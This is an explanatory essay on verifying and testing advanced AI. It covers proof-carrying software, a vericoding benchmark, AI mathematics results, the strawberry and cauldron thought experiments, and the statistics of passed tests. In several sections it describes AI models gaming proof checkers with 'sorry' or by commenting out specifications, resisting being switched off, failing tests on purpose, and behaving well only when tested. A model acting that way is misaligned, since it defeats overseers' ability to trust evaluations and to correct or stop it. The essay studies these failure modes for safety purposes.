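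Commenters objected that the proposal depends mostly on this assumption. People have spent years trying to write a formal version of just one problem on the list, getting an AI to make diamonds, and an AI that could write it would be much more than a theorem prover. The list also includes a definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned if simulated copies of all living humans, given unlimited time to study the world it had made, would approve of that world. One commenter doubted that this would rule out worlds that merely look good to people. The author accepted that only two or three of the uses were practical with the systems people would build before the singularity.

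The author thought the Collatz conjecture was the easiest item to state formally. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always eventually reach 1. Stating this takes a few lines of Lean, but settling it would do little to make anyone safer. Nobody can yet write formal statements for the uses that would matter most.

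### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines run only software proven to meet its specification. AI systems would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary software with a proof attached. Secure hardware would check the proof and block any software without one. Graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would all work this way. If terrorists used an AI to design a virus, for example, these checks would block, in turn, the design software, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus.

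Unlike Alice's oracle, this plan could limit other people's AI. Factories wouldn't sell powerful chips without the safety checks, so unsafe systems would have few places to run. But the proofs alone wouldn't ensure that anyone joined, so governments would have to require every maker of powerful hardware to follow the same standard. Countries that refused would pose the same difficulties as in other plans for worldwide control.

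A proof about a machine is a proof about a mathematical model of that machine. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that people can precisely model the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems". This is most convincing for digital systems, and one of their own examples is a proof that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But even a model of a digital system can leave something out. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extracted secrets through side effects of how processors run programs, and a proof that ignored those effects would not have ruled out the attacks.

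Biology is much harder. To prove that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, someone would need a formal account of what it does in a human body, including bodies with unusual genes or weakened immune systems, and nobody has one. A synthesiser could still check a sequence against a list of known dangerous ones, and a proof that it always does so would be valuable. But a capable AI might design a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and the proof would not cover it. The proposal looks practical and worth pursuing for bounded equipment with simple rules, but much less convincing when the rule is that people must not come to harm.

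### Code with a proof attached

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) tested how well AI can write software of this kind. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications and uses three languages: Lean, Rust (with a tool called Verus) and Dafny, which was designed for verified programming and fills in many proof steps automatically. The nine models tested usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

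In a talk, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, gave success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Those are the shares of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved. No single model did as well:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |
| Rust, with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |

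Combining the models' results is reasonable here because the checker identifies any success, so nobody has to guess which model to trust. The tasks were small, usually needing fewer than 100 lines, and the models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. On the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct, the best single-model success rate had already risen from 68% to 89% in a little over a year.

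Problems with the specifications will probably last longer. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that someone, usually a model, had translated badly from another language. So in nearly a quarter of these successes, the program was proved to meet a different standard from the intended one. Some specifications were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them.

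The researchers also had to guard against cheating. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny lets a programmer assume something false, from which anything can be proved. A model could also weaken the specification until there was nothing left to prove. The researchers rejected suspicious code and prevented the models from editing the specification. They also prepared for a model to open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, so that the checker would ignore the specification, though none did. A secure test therefore requires controlling what the model submits to the checker.

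### AI mathematics since 2025

AI systems have since come much closer to the ability of Alice's oracle. In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model scored 35 out of 42, and three former winners had to mark its proofs by hand.

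A little over a year later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to or major progress on ten long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) noted that the accompanying Lean files contained no `sorry`. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

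OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations allow smooth fluid motion to break down in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the proof took about 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify.

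On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

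OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be right or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three is a small share of 722, but reviewers had hardly had time to read the rest.

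Mathematicians also complained about how OpenAI released its results. Sutherland wanted it to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, because without them nobody can judge how reliable the model is or which kinds of problem it can't solve. Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists considered whether it was correct.

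In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Alice wanted to ask her oracle about. He had chosen the approach and Claude had supplied key steps, but the proof was in Lean code that he didn't yet fully understand. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct. Reports conflict on how far outsiders have checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* states that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, while its *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists had certified the proof. Until that is clear, it is best to treat the result as probably correct.

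### Whether Bob was right

Bob expected that such proofs wouldn't change the strategic situation, and so far the proofs themselves haven't. But the results may have made the competition worse. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars running its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

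Mathematics connected to computer security is the most likely exception. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, and that it found some. OpenAI claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain hard problems. A practical way to break common encryption would affect banks, armies and AI laboratories trying to protect their models from theft, but it would be more likely to add to the danger than to end it. Alice's oracle could have revealed only that such a method existed, not how to use it.

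Bob's conclusion has held up better than the reason he gave for it. He thought proofs would be of little help because the hard part was thinking up the theorems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suspected the model was posing its own problems, and OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can now do some of the work that Bob said limited his field. But researchers would also be reading the ideas of a system they had no particular reason to trust, which Bob warned Alice against.

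Developers have not adopted the restrictions that persuaded Bob. They publish the proofs, and people study them for ideas. Astra, which produced the ten results in August, was OpenAI's next major general model, not one limited to proving theorems. Bob accepted the plan as safe because the AI would be in a sealed box and output a single bit, so these successes are no evidence that the models would be safe on other tasks.

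An alignment researcher who could state exactly the right theorem might now get a proof within hours, for less than the price of a laptop. But none of the results that made headlines was about making AI safe, and most of what people want from a safe AI has not been stated as a theorem.

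## Testing on small physical tasks

Developers could also give an AI system a small physical job and watch what it does, which tests something that a proof cannot. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's strawberry task, in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a particular plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells but need not match molecule for molecule. Nobody has run the test, and Yudkowsky uses it mainly as a thought experiment about how hard alignment is.

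### What each part of the task is for

According to Nate Soares, the three parts of the task test different things. Copying at the level of cells requires great capability, since nobody can do it today. Getting a strawberry and not something else shows that the developers can direct the system. Doing nothing afterwards shows either that the system is corrigible, meaning it lets its operators correct it or switch it off, or that it understands very well what people mean by inaction.

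The parts of the task are much easier to do separately. A brick meets the requirement to do nothing else, and a simple robot could put two supermarket strawberries on a plate and stop. A powerful AI that nobody could control might copy the strawberry perfectly and then cover the planet with copies. Soares wanted a minimal AGI to end the period of acute danger and then hand over the future to some more careful process, and the task is a small-scale version of that plan.

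Commenters have disagreed about how much capability the task requires. One thought it seemed to need an enormous amount of ordinary work rather than a great insight. Researchers would start with genetically identical ovules, cut the strawberry's genome to the bare minimum, and grow the fruit away from any plant, in the dark and in microgravity, to minimize variation. The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years.

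Another commenter objected that tiny differences between cells would grow with every division, so researchers would have to keep correcting the fruit as it developed. The first agreed, and suggested using light to control growth at points smaller than a cell. If some version of this works, a large number of fairly ordinary AI systems could perhaps complete the task by running experiments for long enough. Passing the test would then be evidence of persistence and good organisation, but not necessarily of the brilliance Yudkowsky had in mind.

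Telling the system what to make is also harder than it sounds. The instruction has to exclude a plastic strawberry that looks right on a webcam and a real one that is poisonous. When Yudkowsky posed this as a research problem, Christiano replied that people would struggle to think clearly about it until they had at least a rough picture of the whole system and of what a goal is inside it. Yudkowsky thought the problem was clear enough for an idealised agent whose goal sorts possible outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but he accepted that the idea of a separate goal is less clear for a neural network trained with rewards. Today's leading systems are networks of that kind, so their developers have no obvious place to specify the goal.

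### Why stopping is hard to specify

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice to explain the problem of stopping. Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps adding water until the workshop floods. When he tries to destroy the broom, it repairs itself and makes helpers that keep pouring.

Suppose the broom is an AI system that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. MIRI's talk *AI Alignment* points out that this looks harmless because it concerns only one cauldron, whereas a rule against letting any human come to harm through inaction would give a robot endless work everywhere. Mickey could make the order look even safer by setting a deadline of one o'clock and counting the cauldron as full at 90%.

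The broom would still have a reason to continue. Because the score is either 1 or 0, a plan's expected score equals its probability of success. A careful reasoner never considers a fact about the world 100% certain, since the broom's camera might be faulty or its memory might be wrong. Another bucket would make it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, and so would a second camera or a guard at the door. As Soares points out in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected score than a 99.9% chance. However much effort the broom has made, there is usually a plan that takes more effort and has a slightly higher expected score.

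The broom also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since that would lower its chance of success. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk Soares gave at Google, therefore turns from the cauldron to the problem of suspend buttons.

In an invented example, one plan has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron and takes 10 units of effort, while another has a 99.9% chance and takes 10,000. A system that maximises its expected score will choose the second, using a thousand times the effort to gain 4.9 percentage points. Designers could try to prevent this in three ways.

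The simplest change is to make the broom a satisficer with a threshold of 95%. Arbital tentatively concludes that this makes the job a proper task, because the broom can no longer keep doing better by choosing ever more laborious plans. But the threshold doesn't favour the less laborious plan. Both plans pass, and so would one that floods the whole workshop, or one that fills the cauldron by one o'clock and then destroys the world.

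Another option is to penalize effort. If each unit of effort subtracts 0.00001 points, the first plan scores 0.9499 and the second only 0.899, so the broom carries a few buckets and stops. With a penalty below roughly 0.000005 points per unit, the broom goes back to the laborious plan, and above 0.095 it does better by doing nothing. The range between these limits is wide only because the example has two plans. Real designers would have to set the penalty before they knew what plans the system would find.

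A charge for effort can also encourage damage, because destructive plans are often cheap. Suppose the broom could burst the water main, which takes 2 units of effort and has a 97% chance of filling the cauldron along with the rest of the room. To rule this out, the designers could add a charge of 0.001 points for each unit of side effects:

| Plan | Chance of success | Effort | Side effects | Score after charging for effort | Score after charging for both |
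|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a few buckets | 95% | 10 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Keep pouring and guard the cauldron | 99.9% | 10,000 | 500 | 0.899 | 0.399 |
| Burst the water main | 97% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.970 | −0.030 |

With both penalties, the broom finally chooses the plan Mickey wanted. The difficulty now is defining what each penalty counts. If the designers count only the broom's own effort, it can build a helper to do the work. If they forget to count water on the floor, the broom again chooses to burst the water main.

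Soares shows how many things matter by writing out part of a human's scoring for the same job. It still gives 1 point for a full cauldron, but subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone dies, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny, "and a whole lot more". Even with a complete list, the broom would have to estimate very small risks correctly. Raising the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% gains 0.0009 points on this scale, and an extra risk of death of about one in a billion would cancel that gain.

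Designers could avoid the list by penalizing any difference from what would have happened if the broom had done nothing. This would cover effects that nobody had thought of, but it would also penalize the ones people want. If Mickey saw the full cauldron and went to bed early, his early night would count as a side effect, and the broom could improve its score by keeping him awake. An ideal measure would separate the normal consequences of a finished job from everything else, but making that distinction requires something close to the human judgement that the designers were trying to do without.

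Even a perfect rule for the cauldron would cover only the system's main goal. Arbital warns that some process inside the AI might try to improve something else, such as its use of memory, with no stopping point. Soares therefore uses "task AGI" only for a system whose internal optimising routines are also limited.

Language models do not contain an explicit score like the broom's, so the example describes them only loosely. But developers train them with rewards, and a reward for finishing a job, with no penalty for excess, would teach a model that it can overdo the job without penalty. The three remedies are still useful as a list of what to measure in a test. Testers could record whether a system succeeded, how much computing, money and equipment it used, and what it changed that the job didn't require.

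### The dispute over the task

Several commenters on Soares's account thought the strawberry task was a poor guide to the problem. One argued that it would be far harder to build an AI that copies a strawberry and stops than one that makes lots of dogs. The commenter reasoned that some people care about dogs, so at least some intelligent minds can have that goal, but that it would be very hard to raise a child to care about little besides copying a strawberry.

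The same commenter found "do nothing else" even less natural. They argued that training builds habits of thought that activate in particular situations, and that whatever habits produced the first strawberry would activate again and lead the AI to look for a way to produce another. The AI would realise that it had to survive to make the next one. Even an AI that had bred one puppy would probably want to breed a second.

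This argument relies heavily on how human minds develop, as the commenter partly acknowledged. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope warns about a related comparison, between evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped people only indirectly, through their genes, while developers train the whole of an AI system. Developers might therefore produce goals that no human upbringing could. Language models also already finish a reply and wait for the next message, but a model that has learned when to end a message may not have learned to leave the world alone.

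The commenter also objected that even an aligned AI might fail the test. About 1.8 people die every second, so if making the strawberries took a day, more than 150,000 people would die in that time. Afterwards the AI would have to do nothing while other people built dangerous AI. An AI that cared about human life would have a strong reason to do something else. A system could therefore be safe enough to get humanity through the arrival of AGI and still fail the test, so the strawberry task may be harder than the problem people need to solve.

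The objection is strong against a system that has adopted human values as its own and acts on them without orders, but weaker against a task AGI, which would leave decisions about saving lives to its users. Soares's test is meant for task AGI. Another commenter doubted that task AGI is easier to build, and thought corrigibility was so ill-defined that developers would do better to have an AI learn its user's preferences directly. Developers who take that approach have much less reason to care whether the AI can make strawberries and then stop.

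Another complaint was that nobody has specified what "nothing else" rules out. The atoms for a new strawberry have to come from somewhere. The AI would presumably have to invent new technology, and even if it did all the research in simulation, the computers would use energy and someone would have to make the first physical parts. This critic also doubted that "identical on the cellular level" has a precise scientific meaning.

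A defender of the task replied that the phrase only forbids the AI from steering the large-scale state of the world. People could put all the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and ask the AI to work with those. Testers could watch that boundary, but it wouldn't fully settle the matter, because the defender also wanted to exclude indirect effects that the AI intends and allow those it doesn't. A technician might leave the stadium with a new idea about cell growth, and nobody could tell from watching whether the AI had intended that.

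The critic preferred a test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. People can easily see whether anything outside the home has changed. The critic added that if alignment is as difficult as Yudkowsky believes, making coffee reliably should be just as hard.

The defender thought the coffee task would be much easier, because the robot could be far less intelligent and people understand coffee well enough to supervise every step. A person could even steer the robot by remote control. The strawberry task, by contrast, resembled the pivotal acts that the defender considered most promising, both in difficulty and in the kind of problem it posed.

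How well that reply works depends on which pivotal act people have in mind. Copying a strawberry is a sensible rehearsal for acts that involve building new machines at the molecular scale, but it has much less in common with securing the world's software or persuading governments to stop. Developers can run the coffee test repeatedly and learn from failures, but it is easy enough for a weak system to pass.

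### Robots in homes and factories

The physical tests that developers run are much closer to making coffee than to copying strawberries. *π0.5* (April 2025), a paper from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one of the more demanding ones. The company's model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company put robots running the model in homes that were not in the training data and asked them to tidy kitchens and bedrooms, for example by putting dishes in the sink. Robots often fail at this kind of job because every home is different. The company found that after training in about 100 places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home.

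In November 2025, the company's *π\*0.6* added learning from practice. The robots attempted a job, people took over to correct some of their mistakes, and the model learned from both the attempts and the corrections. On some of the hardest jobs, this more than doubled the work the robots finished per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company ran these tests itself, on jobs that it chose and had trained for.

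Longer and more varied jobs went much worse. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household activities, many of which required them to move between rooms and handle several objects in order. The winning team scored about 26%, even with partial credit. Even a robot that completes each step 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time if it can't correct its mistakes.

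### Automated laboratories

Wet-lab experiments, which involve real liquids, cells or chemicals, are closer to the biology of the strawberry task. In December 2025, OpenAI reported on work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying pieces of DNA into bacteria. Human scientists carried out the experiments and gave the results to the model, which proposed further changes. The best combination of changes made the method 79 times as efficient. The companies deliberately chose a harmless biological system.

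In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported a trial with less human labour. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique uses the machinery of cells to produce proteins without keeping the cells alive. The model designed batches of experiments, the laboratory's robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures and reduced the cost of making the protein by about 40%.

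Before the robots ran each design, a program checked that the equipment could physically carry it out. People still loaded the chemicals and helped improve the procedures, and the result covered only one protein. The experiment is a good example of a bounded task because the model could choose the mixtures, but the equipment limited what it could do with them, and anyone could check the cost and the amount of protein afterwards.

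### How far this is from the strawberry

Robots have probably improved since these tests, but they are still very far from being able to do the strawberry task. Plant cells are usually between a hundredth and a tenth of a millimetre across, and a strawberry contains millions of them. A robot can be several millimetres out and still fold laundry acceptably. The automated laboratory mixed liquids and measured protein as an average over enormous numbers of molecules, but it did not place or shape individual cells.

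The job would also need far greater reliability. Suppose that building the strawberry took 10,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success. Without corrections, the chance of every step succeeding would be about one in 22,000. Corrections would help only if the system could monitor the inside of the growing fruit well enough to detect each mistake, and someone would have to invent the tools for that.

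The espresso and protein results are evidence about the first two parts of Soares's test, capability and direction, at a modest level, but they are hardly evidence about the third. The espresso robot stopped when people ended the session, which it had no way to prevent. GPT-5 could not order the laboratory to continue after the sixth round. The equipment and staff set the limits in both cases, so the tests would have ended the same way whether or not the system was inclined to stop.

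## What a run of passed tests shows

A developer who tests a system many times gets a count of attempts and failures. The count is most informative when the later use involves the same mix of situations as the tests and the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next.

### The rule of three

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 in a row. So if a system does pass 300 in a row, either its failure rate is below about 1% or something fairly unlikely has happened.

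Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations, though deaths could still occur in later ones.

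The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass every test only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the tested system's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the tests.

If a pivotal act were just one more trial of the same kind, about 3,000 tests without a failure would support a 0.1% limit on its chance of failing. That is not many tests, and few people would demand a lower risk from a system that could end the danger from AI. But a large operation might involve a million decisions. If each resembled one test and a single failure would be fatal, keeping the total risk to 1% would require a failure rate of one in 100 million per decision. Supporting that rate would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

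### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not absurd, since it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

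If someone starts with no opinion about a program and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it works for another *t* hours is, under certain assumptions, *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 1% chance of another 100,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the program would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. A practical amount of testing can therefore justify that much confidence only for someone who had most of it before the testing began.

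Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

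Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures are fixed first. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

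Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Developers who use one AI model to check another should expect the same problem, especially if both models were trained on much the same data.

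Computers have become much cheaper since then, and AI systems are unusually easy to test in bulk because developers can run thousands of copies at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that simulation had made very long tests feasible, and denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish. As the number of tests grows, however, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the results can detect a failure. After a million clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of three in a million, but hardly anyone could be that sure that the results were marked correctly.

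### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model that refuses such a request nearly every time may still have a small chance of answering it. They estimated this chance for each request, took the ten highest values, and plotted them on a scale where the most extreme values tend to fall along a straight line. They then extended the line to forecast the model's chance of answering the riskiest request in a much larger set.

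If each of 10,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. In experiments that used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. But the method assumes that later requests will be of the same kind as those in the test. The largest sets in the experiments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of requests.

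Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how a forecast of this kind can go wrong. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to do something it should refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts from real users will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones, extrapolating from the test results won't give a reliable forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

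One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures more closely follow the line used to forecast them. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a simple grid with rare traps. The idea is promising, but its success on rare failures depends on the training including some of them.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model would produce harmful answers. Testers make an unsafe version of the model that produces them more often, then correct for the difference between the two versions. This needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous, and the danger would be greatest with a system powerful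 enough for a pivotal act.

### When trials are not independent

Many AI tests are variations on a few themes. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios with 100 wordings each, and a system that passes one wording of a scenario always passes the rest. Passing all 3,000 then counts as only 30 trials, so the rule of three supports a failure rate below about 10%, not 0.1%. Real tests usually fall somewhere between this complete overlap and full independence.

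If testers aren't sure whether their trials are independent, more clean results can eventually make them less confident. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives this result for cautious assessors of software. Suppose, for example, there is a 95% chance that the tests are independent and the system fails one in 10,000 of them, and a 5% chance that the system fails in 10% of situations but every test repeats the same situation. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the first description is right falls to about 89%. After 50,000, it is only about 12%, because a system that fails one in 10,000 independent tests should have failed about five times by then. The perfect record suggests that the tests are repeating one situation.

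This doesn't happen if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also produce a perfect record. That possibility is reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system but much harder to believe for a large language model.

### When the system or its use changes

Test results apply to the version of the system tested. If testers find a fault and the developers fix it, the fix may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain full confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

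Repairing a neural network is less precise than repairing ordinary software. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that developers can't adjust a network to remove one particular error, because they don't know which part of the network caused it. They can train the network further, but this may also change its behaviour in other situations. Developers also give models new tools, longer memories and different instructions after testing, and each change makes the earlier test results a little less relevant.

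Some of the old evidence may still count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using a self-driving vehicle's record before a software change to support claims about its safety afterwards. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement. That may be fair for a small correction to a car's software, but it is much less safe when developers have made an AI system more capable, because greater capability may bring new ways to fail.

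A developer's record with earlier systems is some evidence about the next one. If *n* earlier systems all turned out well, and nothing else is known, a standard formula gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too, so eight successes give 90%. Even this modest figure holds only if the ninth system is similar to the first eight, and Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

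The most serious difficulty arises when the real task is unlike any of the tests. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that a doubtful assumption is false and, to be cautious, supposing that the system fails whenever it is. Suppose passed tests support a failure rate of 0.1%, but the developers are only 90% sure that the tests resemble the real task. Their cautious estimate of the risk is then slightly over 10%. Passing another million tests of the same kind would reduce the 0.1% but not the 10%. To reduce the 10%, they would need tests more like the real task or a better understanding of the system.

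### Three kinds of system

To illustrate what tests can and can't rule out, suppose that before testing, developers think there is a 60% chance that their system is sound and will never fail, a 30% chance that it has an ordinary flaw that makes it fail 5% of tests, and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when tested. These numbers are hypothetical.

The system then passes 100 tests, and the developers use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. For each kind of system, they multiply the starting probability by the chance that such a system would pass all 100 tests. They then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

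| Kind of system | Before testing | Chance of passing all 100 | Product | After testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 100% | 0.600 | 85.5% |
| Ordinarily flawed | 30% | 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| Well behaved only when tested | 10% | 100% | 0.100 | 14.2% |

The tests have almost ruled out an ordinary flaw. But a sound system and one that behaves well only when tested would both pass every time, so the first is still six times as likely as the second, as it was at the start. Both have become more likely because they share the probability that the flawed system lost. Passing more tests will raise the probability that the system behaves well only when tested, toward a limit of one in seven.

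Passing the tests can even raise the estimated risk of the real task. Suppose the ordinarily flawed system would fail at the task 5% of the time and the third kind would always fail. The overall risk then rises from 11.5% before the tests to about 14.3% after them. In this simplified model, a failed test would have put the risk at only 5%, because only the ordinarily flawed system ever fails one.

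Real systems are unlikely to behave so perfectly under test. If the third kind slips in 1% of tests, it has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests without a slip, and the probability that a system with that record is of the third kind is about 6%. After 300 clean tests, that probability is below 1%. If the third kind slips only once in 1,000 tests, the probability is still about 13% after 100 clean tests, and getting it below 1% takes nearly 3,000.

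Testers learn from a slip only if they notice it. If they miss half of the slips, then after 100 clean results there is still about a 9% chance, instead of 6%, that the system is the kind that slips in 1% of tests. Checking transcripts more carefully, or making tests harder to tell from real work, may therefore help more than running more tests. Some current models recognise when they are being tested, so the third kind of system is a real possibility.

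Tests also do little to settle disagreements about how likely the third kind was at the start. Someone who started with a 1% chance of it and a 69% chance of a sound system would put it at about 1.4% after 100 clean tests. Someone who started with 40% for it and 30% for a sound system would put it at about 57% after the same tests, and both would have reasoned correctly. Bringing their estimates closer would take a test that the third kind and a sound system are likely to handle differently, or reasons for one starting point over the other that don't depend on test results.

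### What passes and failures show about ability

A capability test is easier to interpret when the system passes than when it fails. If a system proves a theorem or makes a good espresso, it can do so at least under those conditions, so a pass sets a lower bound on its capability. This holds only if the system didn't see the answer in training, guess it or fool the marker. Even a genuine pass doesn't show that the system is reliable. A model that solves one problem in a hundred can produce an impressive proof and still be a poor choice for a job that allows only one attempt.

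A failed test doesn't set an upper bound on what a system can do, because the system might have succeeded with clearer instructions, better tools, more time or some extra training. It might also have failed on purpose, or have needed more attempts, as Jones and colleagues found with requests that a model usually refused. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt will probably fail ten times in a row, but by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. If a program can check the result, as with formal proofs, a user may need only one success.

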